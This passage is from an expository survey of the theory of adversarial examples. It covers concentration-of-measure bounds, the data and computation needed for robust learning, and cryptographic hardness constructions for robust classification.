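The transport distance W₂ treats the distributions as piles of sand. It is the root-mean-square distance that the grains travel when someone reshapes one pile into the other as efficiently as possible. Relative entropy, KL(Q‖P), measures how surprising data from Q would be to someone who expected P, and ignores distance altogether. Talagrand's transport inequality holds for P if, for every Q,

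W₂(Q, P) ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(Q‖P))

In words, a distribution that is only slightly surprising cannot be far away. The constant σ has the same units as distance, and Dohmatob interprets it as the natural noise level of the class.

The inequality leads to adversarial examples in a few lines. Restrict P to the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which have probability μ. The relative entropy of this restricted distribution is ln(1/μ), so its transport distance from P is at most σ√(2 ln(1/μ)). Now restrict P instead to the safe inputs, those more than ε away from every error, and let s be their probability. Their transport distance from P is at most σ√(2 ln(1/s)). Moving the wrong inputs onto the safe ones means carrying every grain farther than ε, and going by way of P cannot be shorter than the direct route. Therefore

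ε ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/μ)) + σ√(2 ln(1/s))

Once ε exceeds the term with μ, the safe share s must fall rapidly. When ε is twice that term, s is at most μ, so a classifier with 99.9% accuracy has at most 0.1% robust accuracy. On the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, where σ is about 0.045, this classifier reaches that limit at ε = 0.33. The exact argument with caps gives 0.28, so the more general proof gives a slightly looser bound.

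Many distributions satisfy the inequality: Gaussians, other log-concave distributions (whose density has a single peak and falls away steadily from it), uniform distributions on spheres and similar curved surfaces, and the result of passing any of these through a smooth function. But the size of σ matters as much as whether the inequality holds. For a Gaussian, σ is the standard deviation in the direction where the data varies most, so a class that varies widely in even one direction gets a weak guarantee, which was the obstacle with the MNIST digits.

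Dohmatob uses the corrupted-instance definition, but the theorem still does not apply to perfect classifiers, because ln(1/μ) is infinite when μ is zero. The theorem measures distance along the set of inputs that the class can produce, so if the classes do not overlap, the changed input still belongs to its original class.

In a corollary, the same paper reduces the required budget for ℓ∞ changes by a further factor of √n, but the proof contains an error. It assumes that a point within an ℓ2 distance of ε√n from the error region is also within an ℓ∞ distance of ε, which is false if the whole difference is in one coordinate. A counterexample is a standard Gaussian class in 500 dimensions with a classifier that errs only when the first coordinate exceeds 3.09, which happens 0.1% of the time. According to the corollary, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.33 should raise the robust error to at least 99.9%, but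 it rises only to 0.3%, because the adversary can only lower the threshold to 2.76. The main theorem does not depend on the corollary.

Dohmatob also attacked a small network trained on MNIST that had 98% accuracy. Its accuracy declined slowly as the attack budget grew, then collapsed. He suggests that the digits may have concentration of measure too. The collapse is weak evidence for this, because a fragile network can show the same pattern on data where a robust network is possible. The half-space that Gilmer and colleagues constructed is evidence against it.

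### Images from a smooth generator

None of the results so far in this section apply to a perfect classifier, but the theorem in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) does. It uses the changed-prediction definition and assumes that images come from a generator, a function g that turns a list of d independent standard normal numbers, called the latent vector, into a picture. Many image generators of the time worked this way.

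They also assume that g is smooth, meaning that a small step in the latent vector changes the picture only slightly. In the simplest version, g has a Lipschitz constant L, so a latent step of length t changes the picture by at most Lt.

Any classifier of pictures also divides up the latent space, since each latent vector produces a picture and each picture gets a label. The latent vectors are Gaussian, so the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to these regions, whatever their shape. Most latent vectors lie a short step from a region with another label, and smoothness turns this into a short distance between pictures. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, the share whose label changes after some change of length at most η is at least

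1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

For η = 2L this is 83%. To judge whether 2L is small, Fawzi and colleagues rescale the pictures so that their typical length matches that of the latent vectors, about √d. With L = 1, a change of 2L is 20% of the picture's length when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000. If L grows as fast as √d, this percentage no longer shrinks as d increases.

More labels make the classifier more vulnerable. By the exact form of the bound, a change of size L/2 is enough to change the label of at least 38% of pictures when there are two equally common labels, and at least 63% when there are ten. The bound is exact when a flat boundary separates two labels in latent space and the generator stretches every distance by the full factor L. Classifiers that break the latent space into many scattered regions do worse.

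The changed picture in this proof is an output of the generator, so the attack does not rely on inputs the classifier would never receive. Allowing arbitrary changes can make the adversary stronger, but a classifier can limit this advantage by first replacing each input with the nearest picture the generator can produce. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the classifier's robustness to arbitrary changes is then at least half of its robustness to changes within the generator's outputs. They also show that two classifiers that nearly always agree must share many adversarial examples, which may explain why attacks on one network often work on another.

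To get numbers, they trained a generator called DCGAN, with 100 latent numbers, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers in which the task is to read the central digit. They estimated its smoothness by searching for the latent steps that changed the picture most. The table gives the size of change, as a share of typical picture length, that is enough to alter the label of a quarter of the pictures:

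| | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any classifier | 36% | 10% |
| Ordinary networks, generator's outputs only | 3.1–3.3% | 0.48–0.59% |
| Ordinary networks, any change | 0.39–1.4% | 0.02% |
| Adversarially trained network, generator's outputs only | not tested | 0.83% |
| Adversarially trained network, any change | not tested | 0.20% |

The limits are far above what the networks achieved and also large in absolute terms. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28. A tenth of that is 2.8, more than five times the benchmark's ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so the theorem guarantees little at that budget.

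L may be too large for the bound to be useful for real images, and the experiment supports this objection. In latent space, where the limit does not depend on L, it is 1.6% of the typical length of a latent vector for both datasets, and the SVHN networks reached about 0.6%. Converting the limit from latent vectors to images multiplies it by about 6 for CIFAR-10 and by more than 20 for SVHN, so much of the gap between theory and practice comes from the smoothness estimate.

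Fawzi and colleagues think the estimate may be too cautious, since it uses the steepest direction around each latent vector and an adversary may not need that direction. If they are right, the true limit for CIFAR-10 is below 10%, but the theorem does not show how far below. Calculating L from the network's weights would not settle this either, because the usual method, which Dohmatob mentions, multiplies together the greatest stretch of each layer and gives only an upper bound on L.

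The generator's pictures also differ from real photographs. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a limit on the average distance still holds if the generator is only approximately right, but the limit increases by the transport distance between the two kinds of image. The limits in the table don't include this increase.

As with the density cap, if human answers are stable, then photographs do not meet the theorem's assumptions, so they could not come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. Fawzi and colleagues accept this consequence. They see no contradiction with 100 latent numbers, where the limits are still large, but expect that one could arise with many more.

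One reason the theorem's limit on robustness may not hold for real data is that generating such data may require abrupt jumps. The general form of the theorem allows jumps, but if neighbouring latent vectors can produce pictures a distance s apart, it guarantees nothing for changes shorter than s. For example, any generator that produces both concentric spheres has to jump by at least 0.3 between them. Similarly, a smooth generator of cats and dogs would have to produce pictures that are part cat and part dog with non-negligible probability, but real photographs of such animals are rare.

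## The case that robustness needs far more data

A robust classifier may exist even when the training data holds too little information to identify it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this can happen even with very simple data. In the paper's main setting, one training example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but robustness requires a number of examples that grows with the square root of the data's dimension.

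### One example or many

In this model, each input is a list of d numbers, and so is a hidden pattern θ. An input is made by adding random noise to θ for the positive class or to −θ for the negative class. The noise in each number follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In the simplest version, every entry of θ is +1 or −1.

With d = 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and σ = 4.8, the noise in each number is almost five times as large as the pattern. Someone who knew θ could still tell the classes apart easily by multiplying each number of the input by the matching entry of θ and adding up the results. For a positive input, the pattern contributes 3,072 to this sum, while the noise typically adds or subtracts only about 266, because its random terms mostly cancel.

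A learner does not know θ but can estimate it by reversing the signs of the negative examples and averaging all the examples. The learner then uses this average, w, as its weights in place of θ. With a single example, w is that example, noise included. The score of a new positive input still averages 3,072, but its random part grows to about 1,300. The score has the wrong sign for only 0.9% of inputs.

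An ℓ∞ adversary can change every number by ε, each in the direction that lowers the score. Together these changes lower it by

ε · ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d| )

The sum in brackets is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. For the true pattern it is 3,072, so the average score stays positive until ε reaches 1. For the weights from one example it is about 12,000, because noise raises the average size of a weight from 1 to 3.9, and the average score falls to zero at ε = 0.26. The noise in the weights does little harm on ordinary inputs because it is independent of the noise in the input, so their products mostly cancel. But the adversary chooses each change according to the sign of the corresponding weight, so the effects all add up.

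More examples reduce the noise in the weights. For d = 3,072 and σ = 4.8, the averaging classifier has roughly these error rates:

| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Error without attack | Robust error, ε = 0.25 | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.9% | 48% | 99% |
| 4 | 2.1 | below 0.01% | 1.6% | 57% |
| 14 | 1.3 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 55 | 1.03 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

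An average of n examples has noise of size σ/√n. While this noise is larger than the pattern, the weights average about 0.8σ/√n in absolute value, so the attacked score becomes positive on average only after roughly 0.64ε²σ² examples. One example still gives good ordinary accuracy when σ is as high as a constant times d^(1/4). At that limit, σ² is proportional to √d, so the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to ε²√d. For CIFAR-10 images, √d is about 55.

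Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times ε²√d examples bring the averaging classifier's robust error down to 1% for budgets ε up to 1/4. Very small budgets require no extra data, since one example is enough if ε is at most a quarter of d^(−1/4), which is 0.034 for d = 3,072.

### Why a better learner does not help

To rule out the possibility that averaging is just a poor method, Schmidt and colleagues prove a lower bound for every learner, including improper ones with unlimited computing power. They draw the entries of θ at random from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, so the learner can learn about θ only from the training examples. The proof has three steps.

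1. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is the average of the examples, shrunk towards zero by a factor of n/(σ² + n). Call this estimate m. As far as anyone can tell from the training data, new positive inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on m, and new negative inputs follow the same distribution centred on −m.
2. The adversary subtracts m from every positive input and adds m to every negative one. Both classes now follow the same distribution, centred on zero, and no classifier can do better than guess.
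3. This attack stays within the budget if no entry of m is larger than ε. A typical entry has size √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d entries is around √(2 ln d) times that, so the attack is affordable as long as n is small.

A budget of 0.5 is too small to erase a pattern whose entries have size 1, but large enough to erase the part of the pattern that the learner has found so far. The attack depends only on the training data, so the same change works against every classifier trained on those examples. This may be another reason attacks on one network often work on others.

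The expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d) whenever n is at most ε²σ²/(8 ln d). No proof of this kind could give a bound above one half, since a classifier that always gives the same answer is right about one of the two classes under any attack. When σ² is proportional to √d, the lower bound on n matches the number of samples averaging needs, up to a factor of ln d.

The match is only in the rate of growth, and the constants are too weak to prove that robustness needs more data at the size of a CIFAR-10 image. For d = 3,072 and σ = 4.8, the lower bound is 0.36ε², which is less than one example for any budget ε up to 1. The figure of 55 is therefore only a guide to scale. The table does show an increase in the data needed at this dimension, but only for the averaging classifier.

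The gap also depends on the noise level, which Schmidt and colleagues set to roughly the highest value that still allows learning from one example. With σ = 1 instead of 4.8, the weights from a single example give a robust error below 0.01% even at ε = 0.75. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that real images may be less noisy in this sense. They also note that the lower bound is an average over all possible patterns, so a learner with some advance knowledge of θ could need fewer examples. Convolutional networks have a little of this knowledge built in, because they treat all parts of an image alike.

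### Black-and-white pixels and experiments on images

When Schmidt and colleagues were writing, networks for MNIST digits already had about 90% robust accuracy under large ℓ∞ changes, which seems to conflict with the Gaussian result. Their explanation is that most pixels in these digits are almost fully black or white, which they modelled with inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite patterns of signs, and each coordinate of an input matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ.

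For d = 3,072, a match rate of two in three (τ = 1/6) is enough for a learner to get below 1% ordinary error from one example. Linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum with a cut-off, cannot reach low robust error at budgets above 3τ (0.5 here), however much data they have. At smaller budgets, they need many more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. But a classifier can first round every number to +1 or −1, whichever is closer. An ℓ∞ change smaller than 1 cannot change a number's sign, so rounding undoes the attack, and one example is enough for robustness too.

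The two models are equally easy for ordinary learning, but the amount of data they need for robust learning differs by a factor of about √d. So ordinary accuracy on a dataset is a poor guide to how much data robust learning will need.

The idea carried over to real digits when Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed filters that approximately round pixel values. The network then needed far fewer training images to become robust, and even with ordinary training it nearly matched the best robust accuracy of the time at ε = 0.1. The original network could have learned such filters but evidently needed more data to do so. The filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

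They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers), and kept the best result at each size. Reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough for both accuracies to level off, and ordinary accuracy did so well before robust accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network withstood attacks on nearly all of its training images but only 47% of test images. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%, so the overfitting mainly affected its robustness. This is good evidence that these networks, trained this way, had too little data. It does not show that every learner would need more, and the MNIST filters give reason to doubt it, because adding them was a small change to the network that greatly reduced the need for data.

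### Counting the candidates

Bubeck and colleagues replied that if robust classifiers exist, a learner can usually find one with a moderate number of examples, given unlimited time. Suppose the learner has a list of N candidate classifiers and knows that at least one of them makes no robust errors. It discards every candidate that makes a robust error on a training example. A candidate with a robust error of 1% gets through n examples with probability 0.99ⁿ. The chance that any such candidate gets through is at most N · 0.99ⁿ, which becomes small once n is a little more than 100 times the natural logarithm of N.

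So the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Their theorem extends this to lists where the best candidate has some robust error δ. To end up with a robust error of at most δ + δ′, it is enough to have on the order of

( (δ + δ′) / δ′² ) · ln N

examples. In the Gaussian model with entries of +1 and −1, there are 2^d possible patterns, so ln N is about 0.69d, and a number of examples proportional to d is sufficient. Averaging needs only about √d, but the theorem covers many tasks for which no such shortcut is known.

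For tasks that vary continuously, the list would be infinite. Bubeck and colleagues therefore use a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every possible distribution is close to one on the list. A classifier that withstands changes of length ε on one distribution withstands changes of length ε − ε′ on any other whose points are at most ε′ away, so a finite list is enough if a small loss of robustness is acceptable. If each class comes from a generator network, the logarithm of the list's length depends mainly on the number of weights in the network.

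They count this as evidence against the second explanation. It is strong evidence that robustness doesn't need exponentially many examples, but a number proportional to the dimension can still be a burden. With d = 3,072 and a target of 1% robust error, the argument above requires about 210,000 examples, about four times the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The method also has to check 2^d candidates, which no computer could do, so the theorem leaves open whether a fast algorithm exists.

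### Examples without labels

The extra examples may not need labels, a possibility that Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues pursued in 2019. In the Gaussian model, for example, a learner with one labelled example can already label new inputs with about 99% accuracy. It can then label a large collection of unlabelled inputs, treat its guesses as correct, and average the whole collection.

For d = 3,072 and σ = 4.8, wrong guesses shrink the pattern in the average by only about 2% and tilt the average towards the first example by less than 0.01 in a typical entry. With 55 unlabelled inputs, the result is almost as robust as with 55 labelled ones. In this model, robustness needs more inputs but hardly any more labels, and unlabelled photographs are much cheaper to collect than labelled ones. Later work improved robust accuracy by using artificially generated images.

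The method needs a first classifier with good ordinary accuracy. If that classifier guessed at random, the positive and negative inputs in the average would cancel out.

### Guarantees for any distribution

Unlike results for the Gaussian model, which fixes the form of the data, bounds based on the VC dimension hold for any distribution. For robust learning, such bounds used to rely on showing that, with enough examples, the robust error on the training set is close to the true robust error for every classifier in the class at once. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) reports that all the earlier approaches known to its author did this.

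The class with scattered bad spots shows that this can fail. By combining such classes for every sample size, Montasser and colleagues built a single class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn, however many examples it gets. Their improper learner is guaranteed to learn any class of VC dimension k from a number of examples proportional to k × k*, up to logarithmic factors.

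Here k* is the dual VC dimension, which exchanges the roles of points and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every possible combination of "plus" and "minus" answers occurs on some data point. For linear classifiers k* equals k, so the 2019 guarantee grows with the square of the VC dimension. For some other classes k* is as large as 2^(k+1) − 1, which is where the exponential number came from.

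The two 2026 preprints replaced k × k* with k. If some classifier in the class makes no robust errors, a constant times k/η examples are enough to reach a robust error of at most η with high probability. This is the same order as in ordinary learning. Without that assumption, Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a constant times k/η² examples bring the learner's robust error within η of the best in the class, again as in ordinary learning. Montasser's guarantee for that case is slightly weaker, with extra logarithmic factors.

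### How voting removes the need for more examples

Both preprints use bagging, a method from the 1990s that trains classifiers on random selections of the data and takes a vote among them. In Montasser's version, each selection draws examples with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Hanneke and Shaeiri toss a coin for each example and keep the example if the coin lands heads. The learner runs robust empirical risk minimisation on each selection.

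An adversary can defeat a single classifier with any change to the input that fools it, but to defeat the vote, the same change must fool at least half of the classifiers at once. Montasser proves that for most inputs, any particular change fools only a small share of the classifiers, even if every classifier is vulnerable to some change.

Hanneke and Shaeiri give a short proof. They start with m training examples on which some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. They leave out each example in turn, hold the vote with the other m − 1, and check whether an adversary could defeat the vote on the example left out. For each of the q examples where the adversary succeeds, they record one successful change. They then show that q is at most 60k, however large m is.

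1. There are 2^m possible selections of the m examples, and half of them leave out any given example. If the adversary defeats the vote on that example, at least half of the selections without it produce classifiers that are wrong on the recorded change. That is at least a quarter of all selections.
2. The average selection is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the q recorded changes. This is possible only if at least one selection in 16 is wrong on q/5 or more of them.
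3. A class of VC dimension k can produce only a limited number of different patterns of right and wrong answers on q points, at most (2.72q/k)^k when q is at least k. So at least one pattern with q/5 or more errors must come from a large share of the selections, namely 1/16 divided by the number of patterns.
4. A classifier makes no robust errors on the examples in its own selection. If it is wrong on a recorded change, its selection must have left out that example. All selections that produce the pattern in step 3 have therefore left out the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a share of 2^(−q/5) of all selections do so.

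Steps 3 and 4 can both hold only if 2^(q/5) is at most 16 · (2.72q/k)^k. The left side is already larger at q = 60k, and it grows exponentially with q, while the right side grows only as a power of q.

A new test input is in the same position as an example left out of training, so the expected robust error of the vote is at most about 60k/m. The large constant makes this bound a poor guide to practice. Linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 images have a VC dimension of about 3,072, so the bound guarantees 10% expected robust error only with about 1.8 million examples. However, the proof is designed to be simple, and a sharper one may give a smaller constant.

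A proper learner can succeed when a single classifier from the class can replace the vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri consider classes where, for any collection of classifiers from the class, some classifier in the class agrees with the majority wherever the majority is large enough. The learner can then output that classifier, but the number of examples it needs increases by a factor that depends on how large the majority has to be.

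They suggest using the same kind of vote to reduce overfitting in adversarial training, but did not test this. The proof does not carry over directly because adversarial training only approximates the robust minimiser, and step 4 fails if a network misclassifies its own training images after some allowed changes.

### The cost in repeated training

The proof uses all 2^m selections, which is far too many to run, but a random sample is enough. The sample size has to grow only in proportion to k*, plus a logarithmic term. The runs are independent, so they can run in parallel. The 2019 learner had to train its classifiers one after another and called the robust minimiser on the order of n^k times for n examples.

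Montasser proves that the dependence on k* is unavoidable for learners that know the class only through the classifiers the robust minimiser returns. For any VC dimension k and any number of examples, there are classes with k* = 2^(k+1) − 1 on which every such learner that makes fewer than k* calls to the minimiser can have robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. At k = 10, for example, 2,046 calls are too few.

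The proof relies on pairs of inputs that have opposite correct labels but get the same label from every classifier the minimiser has returned. If a learner has fewer than k* classifiers, it can split them into two groups, each smaller than k*/2, and the class is built so that such a pair exists for every split. Only classifiers that the minimiser has not returned give the two inputs different labels. A random relabelling of the inputs hides which one is positive, so even an improper learner has to guess, however it combines its classifiers. More training examples do not help, because the problem recurs on parts of the input space that the examples do not cover.

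In ordinary learning, a majority vote among three classifiers already achieves the best possible rate, so for the hardest classes robustness requires exponentially more training runs, though no more data. Linear classifiers need far fewer runs because k* equals k for them. Each run may also be intractable.

### How both results can be true

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning when the guarantee must cover all distributions, and they note that the extra data needed in the Gaussian model is specific to a distribution. The two results are compatible because a guarantee for every distribution only sets an upper bound on the data needed for each one. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so this bound is proportional to d for both ordinary and robust learning. Either kind may need much less data on a particular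 distribution. In the Gaussian model, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about √d, both below the bound.

The preprints also show that a number of examples proportional to d is enough to learn linear classifiers under attack, at least for an improper learner. Schmidt and colleagues had left this question open.

They had also left open whether the gap could be larger than √d. A simple example shows that it can reach the ceiling, even when the classes are far apart. Each input consists of a "label number", which is 0.1 for positive inputs and −0.1 for negative ones, followed by 3,072 more numbers. All of these are zero except one, in a random position, which is either 10 or −10. In some positions 10 means "positive" and in the others "negative", and the learner does not know which positions are which.

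One training example is enough to learn that the sign of the label number gives the class, which brings ordinary error to zero. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 can set the label number to zero, so the classifier has to use the large number instead. If no training example had a large number in the same position, the learner can only guess. After 55 examples, the robust error is about 49%, and getting it below 10% takes about 4,900 examples.

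Yet opposite classes are at least 14 apart in this example, and a robust linear classifier exists. It ignores the label number and gives each of the other positions a weight of +1 or −1. Good separation between classes therefore ensures that a robust classifier exists, but finding it may take more than a small training set. Whether a small set is enough depends on whether the easiest features to learn also stay reliable under attack.

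### When the true label can change

All the bounds so far in this section use the corrupted-instance definition, in which the correct answer stays the same when the adversary changes the input. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, use the error-region definition and reach much more pessimistic conclusions. Their inputs are strings of n bits, and the adversary may flip a limited number of bits. They count a class as learnable if the number of examples needed grows at most polynomially in n.

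By this standard, even if the adversary can flip only one bit, the only classes learnable on every distribution are those with a single classifier, or with two that disagree on every input. For example, suppose the true label is either the first bit or the second bit, and the two bits are equal in every input that occurs. A learner can choose either rule and never make an ordinary error. But if the adversary flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, and the training data doesn't show which is right. For at least one of the two possible true rules, the learner's robust error is at least one half.

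This does not contradict the 2026 preprints. Under the corrupted-instance definition, a rule that copies one bit itself has a robust error of 100%, because the adversary can always flip that bit. A guarantee to do nearly as well as the best such rule is therefore trivial to meet.

The difficulty arises even when inputs are uniformly random. Gourdeau and colleagues prove this for monotone conjunctions, which label an input 1 when a certain set of its bits are all 1. These rules are learnable if the adversary can flip up to a constant times log n of the n input bits, but not if the number of flips grows faster than log n. The positive result also covers distributions in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor.

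For example, if inputs have 3,072 bits and the label is 1 only when 40 particular bits are all 1, a random input has the label 1 about once in a trillion. A billion training examples would almost certainly all have the label 0, and a learner that always predicts 0 would be practically perfect on ordinary inputs. But about half of the 40 bits in a typical input are already 1, so an adversary with 25 flips can set the rest to 1 for about 96% of inputs, which changes the true label to 1. The learner cannot recognise these inputs because it has no information about which 40 bits matter. An adversary limited to a few flips would fail against such a long rule, and a short rule would produce enough inputs with the label 1 to learn from.

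Diochnos and colleagues had shown that about √n flips can raise a conjunction learner's error from 1% to one half. Gourdeau and colleagues' result requires far fewer flips because it concerns what a learner can learn from the data rather than how far an existing error region expands.

The method of Bubeck and colleagues has to count robust errors on the training set, which under the error-region definition requires the true labels of changed inputs that are not in the training set. Under this definition, their logarithmic bound therefore does not guarantee that monotone conjunctions can be learned robustly from a number of examples proportional to n, even though there are only 2ⁿ of them. A learner that may ask for the label of any input it chooses does not have this problem. It can identify the conjunction exactly, which leaves no error region for an adversary to reach.

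## The case that robust classifiers exist but cannot be found efficiently

The logarithmic sample bound of Bubeck and colleagues relies on a method that has to search an impractically long list of classifiers. Their third explanation for adversarial examples is that no fast method can replace this search. To support it, they built a task that has a robust classifier and needs few examples, and proved that a broad family of learning methods would take exponentially long to solve it robustly. Later papers extended the result to every fast method, under an assumption from cryptography.

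### Learning from averages alone

In the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, a learner works from averages instead of individual training examples. For each query, it chooses a function that turns any input into a number between 0 and 1, and receives the average of that function over each class, with an error of up to τ. For example, a query could measure the average brightness of the top-left pixel in cat pictures, or the share of dog pictures that a particular network labels correctly. A learner with real data can imitate this by averaging over its examples. Answering T queries with an error of τ takes about T/τ² examples, so an error of 1% requires about 10,000 examples per query, and an error of one in a million requires about a trillion.

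The model covers most common learning methods. Bubeck and colleagues list logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. These methods adjust a classifier according to averages over the data. Each step of stochastic gradient descent uses a small batch of individual examples, so it fits the model only to the extent that its steps behave like approximate averages.

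The model excludes nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the closest training example. It also excludes algebra on individual examples, which can matter a great deal. Suppose that inputs are random bits, and that the label is 1 when an odd number of the bits in some secret set are 1. Any wrong guess at the set, even a close one, gives the right label exactly half of the time, so averages over examples reveal almost nothing about the set. But a learner that sees the examples can treat each one as a linear equation and find the set by Gaussian elimination, which eliminates one unknown at a time.

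A proof in this model therefore doesn't rule out every fast algorithm. In 2018, however, Bubeck and colleagues knew of only one kind of problem that needs exponentially many queries but can still be solved quickly: systems of linear equations over finite number systems, like this one. Their task uses real numbers, so they thought a fast algorithm for it would be a remarkable breakthrough.

### Two classes hidden in a few directions

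The inputs in the task are lists of d numbers that look like pure noise. A direction is a weighted sum of all d numbers, and along almost every direction both classes follow the same bell curve. The classes differ only along a few secret directions.

A small version shows the idea. Suppose that along each secret direction, inputs of class A take the values −1 and 1 equally often. Inputs of class B take the value 0 two thirds of the time, and otherwise √3 or −√3, about 1.73 either way. Writing z for the value along a secret direction, the averages are:

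| Average of | Class A | Class B | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z³ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z⁴ | 1 | 3 | 3 |

These averages are called moments, and the first three are the same for both classes. Yet every value from one class is at least 0.73 away from any value from the other. With 16 secret directions, the distance between the classes is at least 2.9, so someone who knew the directions could build a classifier that withstands every ℓ2 change shorter than 1.46.

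A learner who doesn't know the secret directions gains little from trying a random one. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to all the secret ones. Along it, the first three moments agree and the fourth differs by only about 0.00001. The learner could still succeed by averaging every product of four input numbers and combining the results, but that would take about 3.7 trillion averages.

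Bubeck and colleagues block this approach by matching many more moments. They take the values for the two classes from the roots of successive Hermite polynomials, a standard way to approximate a bell curve with a few points, and then blur the values slightly. With 10 values for one class and 11 for the other, the first 19 moments match. The first informative averages then involve products of 20 numbers, and there are about 2×10⁵¹ such products. Matching more moments also brings the values of the two classes closer together, but adding more secret directions compensates for this.

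The proof uses the fact that a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many sets of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, any of which could be the secret set. The answer to a query is practically the same as for pure noise unless the secret set is among a tiny fraction of these candidates. Each query therefore rules out only a tiny fraction, so the learner needs exponentially many queries.

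So far the task is hard even without an adversary. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues append a number to each input, 0 for class A and a small value ρ for class B. A learner can then quickly find a linear classifier that makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. An adversary with a budget above ρ can erase the difference in this number, leaving the learner only the hidden directions to tell the classes apart.

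With unlimited computing time, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to reach 1% robust error against ℓ2 changes of any fixed length M. But in the statistical query model, reaching 1% robust error against changes of any length above ρ takes exponentially many queries, however small ρ is, even if the answers are far more precise than any realistic dataset would allow. Bubeck and colleagues could not prove the same for nearest-neighbour methods, but they expect these to fail too because distances to the two classes have almost the same distribution.

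### Encrypting the robust signal

Cryptographic assumptions make it possible to drop the restriction to averages. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) gives the clearest construction, which uses a pseudorandom function to turn a string of bits into a single bit using a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the bit quickly, but without it no fast algorithm can predict the bit for a new string better than a coin toss, even after seeing the answers for many other strings.

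Here is a version with a 128-bit key and inputs of about the same length as a CIFAR-10 image. To produce an input with label 0 or 1:

1. Draw a random string of 127 bits.
2. Compute the cipher bit for that string. Keep it as it is if the label is 0, and reverse it if the label is 1.
3. Write each of these 128 bits 24 times in a row, which gives 3,072 bits.
4. Put the label itself in front, as one plain bit.

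The first bit always equals the label, so an ordinary learner soon learns to predict from that bit and makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. The adversary may flip up to 11 bits, but flipping the first bit alone makes this classifier wrong on every input.

Someone with the key can do much better. They ignore the first bit and take a majority vote among the 24 copies of each of the other bits. This recovers the original 128 bits because 11 flips leave at least 13 copies of each bit intact. They then compute the cipher bit for the 127-bit string and check whether the last bit matches it. If it does, the label is 0.

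| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the plain bit | 0% | 100% |
| Comes from a fast learner that ignores the plain bit | about 50% | at least about 50% |
| Uses the key | 0% | 0% |

A learner without the key can see the cipher bits only for the strings in its training examples. A new input has a new string, and predicting its cipher bit means breaking the cipher. A fast learner can't rely on the plain bit instead, because the adversary can set that bit to 0 in every input.

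The obstacle is computing time rather than data. A wrong key matches each training example about half of the time, so 150 examples are enough to rule out practically all of the 2^128 keys except the right one. But searching the keys at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

Repeating each bit 24 times is a simple but wasteful way to protect against flips. Degwekar and colleagues use a better error-correcting code, which recovers the message even if the adversary changes one eighth of the encoded bits. Their proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on them. Gourdeau and colleagues later based a hardness proof on a slightly weaker assumption, that some class is hard to learn in the ordinary, non-robust sense.

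Hanneke and Shaeiri's 2026 guarantee also applies to this task, because a class with one classifier per key has a VC dimension of at most 128. But each training run in their voting method would have to find a key that fits the examples, which would require breaking the cipher.

### Other hard tasks

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gave the first cryptographic version of this argument. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. In the paper's classification task, one class consists of the generator's outputs and the other of truly random strings.

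If the generator turns 1,536 bits into 3,072, it has at most 2^1,536 outputs among 2^3,072 possible strings. The outputs are so sparse that fewer than one random string in 10²⁸ is within 307 bit flips of any output. A classifier that measures the distance to the nearest output can therefore withstand 153 flips. But this classifier would take impossibly long to run, and so would any other accurate one.

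The original list of four explanations missed the possibility that robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to use. Degwekar and colleagues show, without any cryptographic assumption, that this can happen. They replace the cipher with a function that no fast algorithm can compute better than by guessing. A function chosen at random almost certainly has this property. For images, however, human vision is evidence that robust recognition is computable.

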